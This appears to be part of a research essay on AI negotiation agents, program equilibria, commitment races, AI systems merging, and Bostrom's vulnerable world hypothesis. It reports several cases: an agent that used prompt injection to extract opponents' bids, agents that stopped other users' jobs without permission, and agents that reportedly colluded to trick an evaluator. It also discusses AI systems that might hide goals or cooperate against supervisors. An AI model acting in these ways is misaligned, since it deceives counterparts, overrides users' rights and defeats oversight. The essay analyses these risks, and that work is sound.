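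The overall winner prepared for each negotiation by working out its aims, the importance of each issue and the point at which it would walk away. Another successful agent cheated by using prompt injection. It sent its opponents a message that looked like a system instruction, asking them to list three offers, from their opening bid to their final one, and promising that it would not see the answers. This helped it claim more value than any other agent, but its opponents rated it among the worst to deal with.

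Current models are far more capable than GPT-4o-mini and may be harder to fool in this way. But any delegate has to know its principal's limit to negotiate, and a rival that extracts the limit no longer needs to guess whether the principal is bluffing. A human negotiator can also leak a secret, but a forged instruction is unlikely to be the cause.

### Whether better models win

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 market in which AI agents bought and sold belongings for the company's employees. Claude models interviewed 69 people about what they wanted to trade, then negotiated without consulting them again. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. In the version of the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

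Anthropic ran four versions of the market in all. In two, everyone was represented by Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers, in a market where the average price was about $20. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

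People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice, and they rated the fairness of their deals almost exactly as the others did. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results. This could mean that price mattered less to them than getting the right things, but it also suggests that people can lose money through a weak agent without complaining.

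Instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. This seems to contradict the MIT competition, but the competitors had days to test detailed strategies, while Anthropic's employees gave theirs in a short interview. MIT also gave everyone the same model, so its results can't show whether a better model would have mattered more. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up in which agents exchanged books, again found that the choice of model made more difference than the instructions.

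The book market fell short mainly because the agents had too little information about their owners. After a five-minute chat, agents correctly predicted which of two books their owners would prefer 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported that agents told to be tough did slightly better. Some cooperative agents knowingly accepted books their owners had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. Few governments would want a delegate to make similar concessions over territory. Ifeng also reported, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic had been asking law firms how lawyers serve their clients while keeping outcomes fair.

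A more capable model doesn't always get a better deal. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that larger versions of Alibaba's Qwen models got better deals both as buyers and as sellers. But Liang and Xu's *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that which company made a model could matter more than how capable it was. They ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which the buyer knew how strong demand was and the seller didn't. When a model negotiated against a copy of itself, the buyer's average share of the gains was 40 per cent with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Qwen. Alibaba's strongest model was the worst seller against other companies' models, keeping only 27 per cent of the gains.

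Strong models reliably increased the total gains. The weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19 per cent of negotiations, while the strongest group never did. Almost all the negotiations ended in agreement, but they took about three rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. If delay is costly, the extra rounds waste between 21 and 34 per cent of the possible gains.

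The patience set in each agent's instructions had the largest influence on who got what. In the experiment, both agents knew these settings and treated them as true. A real company in a hurry could tell its agent to bluff by acting as though there were plenty of time, and the other side would have to decide whether to believe it.

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people and several leading AI models played the same bargaining games, and the two groups achieved similar total gains. The main advantage of AI negotiators may be that they are cheap enough to use on deals people wouldn't bother with. Walmart already uses them for small contracts with thousands of suppliers. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues expect markets of AI agents to bring unprecedented opportunities for coordination, but warn that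 they could make inequality worse.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

Most of these experiments involved two parties at a time. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied groups whose members all needed the same scarce resource. In one setup, each user had a separate agent, and the agents worked as a team. In the other, a single agent served everyone. The users' requests competed but left room for sensible compromises. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 as a percentage of the best possible score. For the clinic, it gives the percentage of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time without leaving another patient unbooked.

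| What the users shared | Separate agents that could talk | One agent for everyone | Separate agents with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | Better than one agent in groups of 4 or 8 |
| Queue for adding code to a project | 81% | 92% | 97% |
| Clinic calendar | 71% | 84% | 95% |

A fourth test involved group food orders and bookings. In each case one user made a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

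Many failures came from inaction or communication problems and had little to do with greed. As groups sharing a computing budget grew from four users to 16, the share of agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol that did anything fell from 82 to 25 per cent. In the group orders, someone nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often checked out before receiving it. In the clinic, Opus teams did better when they couldn't message each other and relied on shared patient notes.

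GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without permission, on average between four and seven times per run, while Opus agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a group score can improve even when some users have good reason to object.

The single agent's apparent advantage in these results came under conditions that a world government could not count on. The agent received everyone's requests directly and had no interests of its own, and no user tried to deceive it or refused to accept its decisions. The remedies were also fairly modest. In the clinic, giving every agent three instructions was enough for the teams to overtake the single agent. For group orders, the most useful simple change was to block checkout until the agent had read its messages. With this change, 73 per cent of failed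 Opus runs succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when the researchers simply ran them again.

Somebody still had to impose these rules, and Paliskara and colleagues point out that systems that arise on their own may not have a team leader. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. States already have much the same problem with disputes between them.

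### Talks between states

AI has negotiated alliances, but only in a game. In 2022, Meta's AI system Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, a board game in which players make and break alliances, and scored more than twice the human average. Diplomacy players can see every army on the board, whereas governments in a crisis may disagree about how strong each side is and can't start again if the talks fail.

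AI delegates could still help governments prepare for talks and search for deals that cover many issues. An AI mediator might draft joint statements, as the Habermas Machine did. This would solve only a small part of the problem. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents managed to issue a declaration in Shenzhen, but they lacked limits that all three would accept.

A mediator could do more where rivals disagree about who would win a war. Their estimates concern the same fact, unlike a buyer's value and a seller's cost, so they cannot both be right. A mediator that saw both sides' evidence might bring the estimates closer together. But in 1904, Japan would have had to give such a mediator its war plans and be certain that Russia could not obtain them.

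Even a mediator that never repeats a secret can reveal one through its answers. If A asks whether B would settle for 20 and the mediator says no, A learns something about B's limit. A few more questions would give A the exact figure. The mediator would have to restrict the number of questions, as Drexler suggests for inspections, or make a single proposal and stop.

Governments would also worry about who built the mediator. Forethought suggests that a high-stakes mediator could be cryptographically secure and run on transparent code. Both sides could then check that they were using the agreed program, but reading the code would not necessarily expose biases the model learned in training. The models Liang and Xu tested divided the gains very differently under the same instructions. The same concern applies to delegates. A shopper may not notice losing a few dollars to a better model, but a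 government that suspected its delegate was weaker could refuse to negotiate until its own models caught up.

The experiments help least with shifts in power. In Fearon's commitment problem, both sides can already see a deal that would suit them, so they don't need a mediator to find one. But B would still need a reason to believe that A would keep its word.

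## AI systems that read each other's code or merge

B would have a reason to trust A's promise if it could read the program that made A's decisions and see that the program would keep the promise. People can't inspect each other's minds this way, but software can be more transparent. Some theorists therefore expect AI systems to make agreements that human governments could never trust, and a few expect the systems to merge into one.

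### Programs that cooperate after reading each other

Game theorists study this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's code, then cooperates or defects once. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the payoffs below, with the first player's listed first.

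| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **First player defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Without programs, both players defect and get 0. Now suppose each submits a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The codes match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the codes no longer match and the opposing program defects. The player who switched then gets at most 0, so neither player can gain by switching.

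The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called such a stable pair a program equilibrium in 2004, though *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the identical-code program back to the 1980s. He also proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome, fair or very lopsided, that gives each player at least what it could secure against hostile opponents.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that the identical-code program is extremely fragile. If engineers in Washington and Beijing each wrote one but named a variable differently, the two programs would defect against each other.

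One repair is a program that searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate, and defects unless it finds one. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) developed this approach, which tolerates differences in how people write their code. Two such programs can cooperate with each other, even though each must first find a proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, which says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement that both programs cooperate. If a proof of it existed, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The formal system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both programs cooperate. If both programs search long enough,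 they find that proof and cooperate.

Small changes to the rule can have surprising results. Two copies of a seemingly friendlier program, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, defect against each other because finding such a proof makes each one defect, which makes the proof true. Duclaux and colleagues settled an open problem by proving that when this program meets the stricter one, it cooperates while the stricter program defects and gets a payoff of 3.

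Another repair is for a program to simulate its opponent and copy the simulated move, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Cooper and colleagues describe an earlier solution of Oesterheld's, in which the program cooperates with a small fixed probability, say 5 per cent, and simulates its opponent the rest of the time. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations reaches 20 programs on average before one cooperates without simulating. Each program above it then copies that move, back up to the first. An opponent that always defects wins 3 in only 5 per cent of games, so it averages 0.15, when it could have had 2 by cooperating.

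With three players, each program may have to start two simulations, each of which may start two more, so the number of simulations can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. They also prove that without shared random numbers, simulation cannot sustain every agreement that Tennenholtz's result allows.

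### Experiments with language models

Reading an opponent's code used to have little practical value. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where programs received one another's code, the top three programs ignored the code and played at random.

Language models have made it much easier for AI systems to read each other's code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini answered correctly 88 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84 per cent when they also replaced nearly every other name in the code with random text. Far more capable models have appeared since, but a government would want an error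 rate much lower than one in eight before it relied on such a reading for its security.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents running on Kimi K2, a Chinese model, write programs to play against each other. After each of ten rounds, the agents could read their opponent's last program and rewrite their own. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive whenever it helped. The agents told to deceive occasionally wrote code designed to mislead a reader, but they didn't score much better than their opponents.

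The researchers then simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either a cooperative or a deceptive population could last. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain score-maximisers replaced both. The agents' programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first round. After that they relied more on the opponent's past moves, which rivals can observe without exchanging code.

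Glass wrote nine strategies in plain English instead of code. In each round, one player controlled 60 units and could share them equally or take them all. A Claude model read both players' strategies and decided what the player in control would do. The highest-scoring strategy shared only with strategies that would share with it. The strategy that always took everything came last, and the one that always shared came second to last.

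Even strategies that cooperate conditionally can conflict over whom to punish. One of Glass's strategies refused to share with anyone who was generous to exploiters, while another refused to share with anyone who would take from the generous, so the two took from each other. The experiment also didn't test the hardest part of trusting a rival, which is knowing whether it will follow the strategy it publishes, because the model applied every strategy as written.

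Cooperation may not require complete openness. Duclaux and colleagues varied how much eight programs could learn about which opponent they faced. In one test, the programs cooperated only if they were at least 80 per cent confident of facing a program they would want to cooperate with. When the information removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome. At 48 per cent, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty before cooperating needed complete information. Duclaux and colleagues present this partly as a warning, since AI systems that can read one another might also cooperate against the people supervising them.

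### Why a neural network is harder to read

The programs in these experiments are short, and their rules are written out. A large neural network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone with the weights can calculate the network's response to a particular input, but there are far too many possible inputs to try them all, and researchers cannot yet translate the weights into a reliable list of rules. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about a large network's output.

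Simulation doesn't need a proof, but it covers only the situations that the testers try. An AI system that could tell a test from a real crisis might keep every agreement in the tests and break one in the crisis. Duclaux and colleagues also prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, the stable outcomes are the same as if nobody had seen any code, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

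Governments would also be reluctant to exchange weights, because a rival that has the weights can run the model. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues more generally that revealing source code may be impractical. Even if two governments exchanged weights, each would need to confirm that the other was running the network it had shown, perhaps with the chip monitors described earlier.

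An AI system could instead write a short, readable program and put it in charge of a decision, as the agents in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment did. This works only if the program controls whatever the agreement is about. Like a smart contract, such a program could not control an army.

### Racing to commit

Programs that can read each other perfectly can still fail to reach a deal. In the running example, war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so a split of 60 to 40 would be better for both than war. But if A first binds itself to accept nothing below 69, B's best response is to take the remaining 31. B could likewise bind itself first and demand 49. If both bind themselves before seeing the other's demand, the demands add up to 118 and they fight.

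Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents who care only about consequences may want to commit as early as possible, sometimes with disastrous results. The temptation is strong in the example. Demanding 69 gains A 9 if B has not committed and loses it only 1 if B has, because A gets 50 from war and 51 from giving in. A therefore gains on average by demanding 69 if it thinks the chance that B has already committed is below 90 per cent, and the same is true for B with the roles reversed.

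*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows that programs that can read each other's code can still fail to reach an agreement. Suppose two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting. Each person's favourite time is worth 3 to that person and 1 to the other, a third time is worth 1 to both, and no meeting is worth 0. Each person expects the other's program to ask for its owner's favourite time but give way to a program that always insists on a different one. Both people therefore submit programs that always insist on their owner's favourite time, and they don't meet, because neither program contains an instruction to compromise when it reads the other's code.

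Repeated bargaining may help rivals reach fair agreements. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) models two players who can bind themselves to demands. If they bargain only once, neither ever commits to less than the whole prize. But patient players can settle on fair demands almost all the time if they bargain repeatedly, past agreements shape later ones, and committing reduces their payoffs only slightly. Rivals who expect one decisive shift in power are more like the players who bargain once.

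A compulsory delay before commitments become binding would let each side withdraw its demand after seeing the other's, but it might start a new race to withdraw last. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed a way for superintelligent AI to avoid commitment races. Its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in April 2025, and then claimed only that the method might prevent disaster when demands overlap slightly.

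### Making failed bargaining less harmful

Some researchers accept that bargaining will sometimes fail and try to limit the damage. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give an example. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's company unless Bob's AI agent withdraws from a market. Bob has given the agent a surrogate goal, which is to care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 as about stopping the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same and is just as likely to work, but if the agent refuses and she carries it out, Bob is unharmed.

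Alice must believe that the agent will respond to both threats in the same way. If it gave in less often to the harmless threat, she would go back to the harmful one. This is hard to achieve with a language model, because a model that knows a threat is harmless has an obvious reason to refuse. Oesterheld and colleagues tested several methods on 101 scenarios, using older models such as GPT-4. Explaining the surrogate goal to the model worked poorly. A much better method had the model detect the harmless threat, rewrite it as the harmful one, and respond to the rewritten version in a separate session that didn't mention the substitution.

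Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves every party at least as well off no matter how the conflict would have turned out. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) describes two countries disputing a seaway opened by melting ice. Each can send its navy or just announce a claim. If each expects the other to back down, no fixed division will satisfy both.

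*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) works through a similar game called Chicken, in which each player either dares or swerves. The players agree beforehand to write their choices on paper, reveal them at the same time and carry out a better version of the result.

| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
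| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players face the same strategic choice as before. In both versions, daring is the better choice only if the other player dares less than one time in six. Each player can therefore expect the other to choose as it would have in the old version, and they don't need to agree about who would have won. The extra value comes from another option in the game, in which the second player concedes completely, leaving the first with 8 and the second with nothing. The second player would never choose this on its own, but will if the first has promised to hand over between 3 and 5 of the 8.

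The players must keep the agreement even when it hurts them. If both dare, they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance of the original collision. Both would then prefer to cancel the draw, but if they could, daring would no longer be dangerous, giving them a reason to do it more often. Two governments with such an agreement would have to be ready to send their navies into battle if the lottery required it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld note in their 2025 paper that others can at least check afterwards whether the players kept such promises. Giving an AI delegate a surrogate goal requires much more transparency, because the other side has to see how the delegate makes its decisions.

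DiGiovanni and colleagues build the remedy into the programs. If two programs would otherwise clash but specify the same fallback, they switch to it, so the two people in the scheduling example could meet at the third time. For this to work, the programs must read each other precisely, and the players must believe nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. Each player is then guaranteed at least the worst payoff it would get from any efficient agreement, which is 1 in the scheduling example. In the dispute over 100, however, the worst efficient split may be no better for a player than war, in which case the guarantee would help little.

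### Merging into one agent

These methods leave each party with its own goals and a possible reason to break the agreement. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Wei Dai argued that AI systems might remove that reason by merging. If they could verify each other's goals, they could all adopt the same compromise between those goals. Or they could together build a successor that pursued the compromise, and hand over their resources to it.

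This would solve the commitment problem between A and B. Suppose the successor gave A's goals 65 per cent of the weight and B's 35 per cent. Once both had handed over their weapons, A would no longer exist as a separate power that could grow stronger and demand 90 per cent. However, coordinating this successfully would replace the two agents with a single one.

Robin Hanson had suggested that people could live safely among far more capable machines, much as retirees do in a foreign country, as long as the machines used the same laws among themselves as they used with people. Dai concluded that people could not rely on this protection, because machines that had merged would need no laws among themselves. Even rivals that haven't merged can cooperate against outsiders, as European powers did when they divided up Africa. Dai also thought that an AI system that people can shut down or modify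 might be unable to merge with one that they can't, so developers who kept their systems under control might lose out to those who didn't.

In the fictional scenario AI 2027, American and Chinese AI systems design a joint successor, Consensus-1, to enforce a treaty between the two countries. If such a system controlled both countries' weapons, it would closely resemble a singleton. Neither government could confirm its goals with today's methods, so each would have to rely on the assurances of its own AI. If those AI systems had hidden goals, the successor might enforce a bargain between them that served neither government.

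Critics of the merging argument reply that the ability to coordinate comes in degrees. Today's AI systems can't merge. If they get better at coordinating gradually, power should also concentrate gradually, and people could notice the early harms and stop the process. On this view, if people hand over control of the world, they will probably do it when AI systems coordinate only somewhat better than humans, in which case people would never face a perfectly united group of AI systems while still in charge. Laws would also remain useful, because agents with different goals usually do better by legal compromise than by war, even when some are much stronger than others.

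This is reassuring only if people can see the coordination and want to stop it. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. Investigators discovered the coordination, which supports the critics, but only afterwards. Governments might also welcome each new step towards merging, because it would make some useful agreement easier to keep.

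It is also unclear whether AI systems have goals that anyone could separate out and merge. Merging is simplest for systems that rank outcomes by an explicit formula, because an engineer can average two formulas. A neural network's goals may be spread across its weights and mixed with everything else it has learned. Defenders of merging reply that the systems would only need to isolate the parts of their networks that encode goals. They add that systems whose goals were easy to separate would outcompete the rest, because they could merge. That might happen eventually, but it would not help anyone find the goals in existing networks. A system could also alter its goals shortly before a merger to get more weight in the compromise, or hide a copy of itself that kept the old goals.

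If both sides built a successor from scratch, they would not have to extract goals from the old systems, and they could watch its training from the beginning. But before handing over their weapons, they would still need to know what goals the training had produced.

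## The vulnerable world hypothesis and the limits of voluntary agreement

Mergers between AI systems and treaties between governments both require the parties' consent. Someone who wants to destroy a city has no reason to join such an agreement. If a new technology gave ordinary people the power to destroy a city, treaties between rival states would not be enough, even if every state kept them. Bostrom discusses this danger in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) and gives a reason for stronger global governance that doesn't depend only on rivalry between states.

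### Easy nukes

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

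Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret further. If he and Einstein had convinced the American government to ban nuclear physics, universities would have closed their physics departments, and some of the students they expelled would have worked out the reason. An opponent of the ban might have published the secret on principle, and scientists abroad would have discovered it themselves.

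Bostrom imagines a world where people can make nuclear weapons at home from materials such as glass and batteries. In his optimistic scenario, once a few cities had been destroyed, governments would be willing to confiscate these materials and would enforce the ban with paid informants, police raids and summary executions. In his pessimistic scenario, factions would fight civil wars with homemade nuclear weapons until nobody could build another.

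### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". The present world is in this condition, which has three features:

- Limited preventive policing. States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
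- Limited global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when states think their vital security is at stake.
- Diverse motives. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 flu together killed less than half that share of the population. In the Great Depression, world output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less.

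Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, disaster is not certain, because the world might leave the default condition in time or a later invention might provide a defence.

### Who would have to agree

Bostrom sorts the dangers by who would cause the damage and why.

| Type | Who causes the devastation | Bostrom's example |
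|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups who want it | Easy nukes |
| 2a | A few powerful actors, usually states, with strong reasons to attack | A nuclear first strike that the attacker would survive |
| 2b | A great many people who each do slight harm | Global warming several times worse than the real kind |
| 0 | People who don't know the danger is there | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

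Verification and commitment are most useful when the danger is a tempting first strike, because only a few states have to agree. During the Cold War, missiles on submarines helped ensure that each superpower could strike back. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track, missile launches were hard to detect, and nuclear weapons were so fragile that one explosion would wreck others over a wide area. The side that struck first might then have escaped almost unharmed.

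With such a large advantage in striking first, there might be no settlement that both sides preferred to attacking, as in Fearon's example of surprise attack. Inspectors could help by confirming that neither side was building the equipment for such a strike. Inspections would have to begin before the equipment existed, because a promise not to attack would be worth little afterward.

Bostrom isn't optimistic about voluntary agreement. He estimates that getting rid of nuclear weapons could have saved more than $10 trillion, yet decades of effort, including the Cold War treaties, achieved only limited disarmament. Stronger policing inside each country might make matters worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people.

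Voluntary agreement is less suited to cases where millions of people each do a little damage. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some fraction of a year's income, but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent would tempt half the population. Making people more altruistic would not help much. If they held out until the saving reached 2 per cent instead of 1, that would prevent disaster only if the saving fell between those figures.

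Governments can negotiate on behalf of millions of people who can't negotiate with one another. They don't need perfect compliance, because dangerous pollution builds up slowly enough that they can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. The difficulty is getting governments to join. If a country with 1 per cent of the world's people spends $1 billion to prevent $10 billion of damage spread evenly across the world, it gets back only about $100 million, so it would rather let others pay. An escrow contract might help by holding each government's contribution until enough others had paid. Countries have sometimes cooperated without one. Bostrom counts the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, as a success, though efforts against global warming give him little confidence.

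Agreements offer almost no protection against a danger that nobody knows about, since even a perfectly united world would run the dangerous experiment. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a thermonuclear test called Castle Bravo would yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Nine years earlier, others had calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and Bostrom considers it lucky that this calculation was not the wrong one. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes a map of possible technologies that would show in advance where the dangers lie.

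People who want destruction are the hardest case, because they will not post a deposit and the threat of punishment does not deter them. Bostrom finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If 8,000 people each tried to destroy a different city and police stopped 99 per cent of them, the remaining 80 would still destroy 80 cities.

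Bostrom guesses that halving the number of such people would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many people a given technology would require. It might be one, a thousand or a million. Halving the group prevents disaster only if the number required lies between the group's new size and its old one. If the number required is equally likely to fall within any factor of ten, the chance of this is about 10 per cent when the possible range spans three factors of ten, and 5 per cent when it spans six.

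### When every state has to comply

States could still agree to each police their own population. But if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single state with poor safeguards would endanger everyone, so every state would have to join the agreement and comply with it.

Suppose that all 195 states (the members of the United Nations and two observers) adopt a safeguard, and that each has a 99 per cent chance of keeping it working. If their failures are independent, the chance that all succeed is 0.99<sup>195</sup>, or about 14 per cent.

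| States that must comply | Chance that all do, at 99% reliability each | Chance that all do, at 99.9% reliability each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 99.8% |
| 9 (the nuclear powers) | 91% | 99.1% |
| 195 | 14% | 82% |

For a 90 per cent chance that all 195 states succeed, each would need to be about 99.95 per cent reliable. If the figures are annual, then at 99.9 per cent reliability the chance that every state succeeds falls from 82 per cent over one year to 14 per cent over ten.

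A lapse leads to catastrophe only if somebody exploits it. If one lapse in a hundred led to disaster, the 195 states at 99 per cent reliability would face a risk of about 2 per cent a year, or 62 per cent over fifty years. Failures would not be fully independent, because states might buy the same faulty equipment or copy one another's excuses. This would make years with no lapses more likely, but it would also increase the number of lapses in the years that had any.

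This assumes that every state has joined. A state might refuse because its constitution protects privacy. Bostrom says other states would then see it much as they see a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it governed itself admirably in other ways. A holdout can also bargain, since the agreement is not much use without it. Bostrom expects holdouts and domestic opposition to delay some agreements for decades. By the time one reluctant country is ready to sign, another may have changed its mind. The others could force a holdout to comply, but the agreement would then no longer be voluntary.

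There may be no time to reach or enforce a voluntary agreement. Bostrom imagines that a leading biology laboratory publishes a result, and a week later a blogger looking for readers explains how anyone could use it for mass destruction. The world might have only hours or days to respond. The snapback clause in the Iran deal took 30 days to restore sanctions after a complaint, and the Soviet Union took more than six years to agree to dismantle a radar after a satellite found it. A system that had to work within days would have to be in place before anyone knew the specific threat.

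### Preventive policing and global governance

Bostrom concludes that a general ability to withstand black balls would require two things the world lacks. Each state would have to be able to stop almost any individual or small group from carrying out a seriously illegal act. Global governance would also have to be strong enough to make states cooperate on the gravest problems, even when they had strong reasons to refuse.

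To illustrate this policing, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", a deliberately Orwellian name. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI software analyses the encrypted recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send police or a drone. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and AI systems monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom calculates that at about $140 a person each year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

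Governments could build such a system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom accepts that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be risky even if nobody intended to use it. He suggests that structured transparency, with several independent parties approving each use, might reduce that risk, and that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic.

Global governance could take several forms. An institution might order states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and inspect them as closely as necessary, or keep its own arsenal in case someone cheated. It would not have to control trade or taxes, so its powers could be narrower than those of the singleton Bostrom described in 2005. But it would need enough power to overrule any state on the matters states care about most. A superpower that could impose its will on everyone in an emergency would also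 meet this argument's requirements.

Bostrom acknowledges that both surveillance and world government have serious drawbacks. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He says very little about how to weigh these drawbacks against the benefits, including the general benefits of a singleton, and writes that his paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments". He argues only that the possibility of a vulnerable world makes both remedies look better than they otherwise would.

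### Is destruction getting easier?

The economist Robin Hanson (2018) replied to a draft of Bostrom's paper in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He noted that many people in the technology industry believed small groups were becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs or computers, but said he had never seen a data series that showed it. He later added a remark by the writer Kevin Kelly that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had compared weapons on an index of lethality. The index rises ever faster up to the hydrogen bomb, but a nuclear weapon and an AK-47 rifle are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

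This is good evidence against a steady trend but weaker evidence against a sudden jump, because a historian in the easy-nukes world would also have found no trend right up to the discovery.

Hanson also worried that extreme cases lead to bad policy. It may be very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that more government would prevent against unlikely ones it would cause, and he thought Bostrom had looked for new examples only of the first kind.

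Researchers have now made some of the measurements Hanson asked for by testing whether AI gives novices skills in biology that used to require training. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory on tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus. Half could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other half had only the internet.

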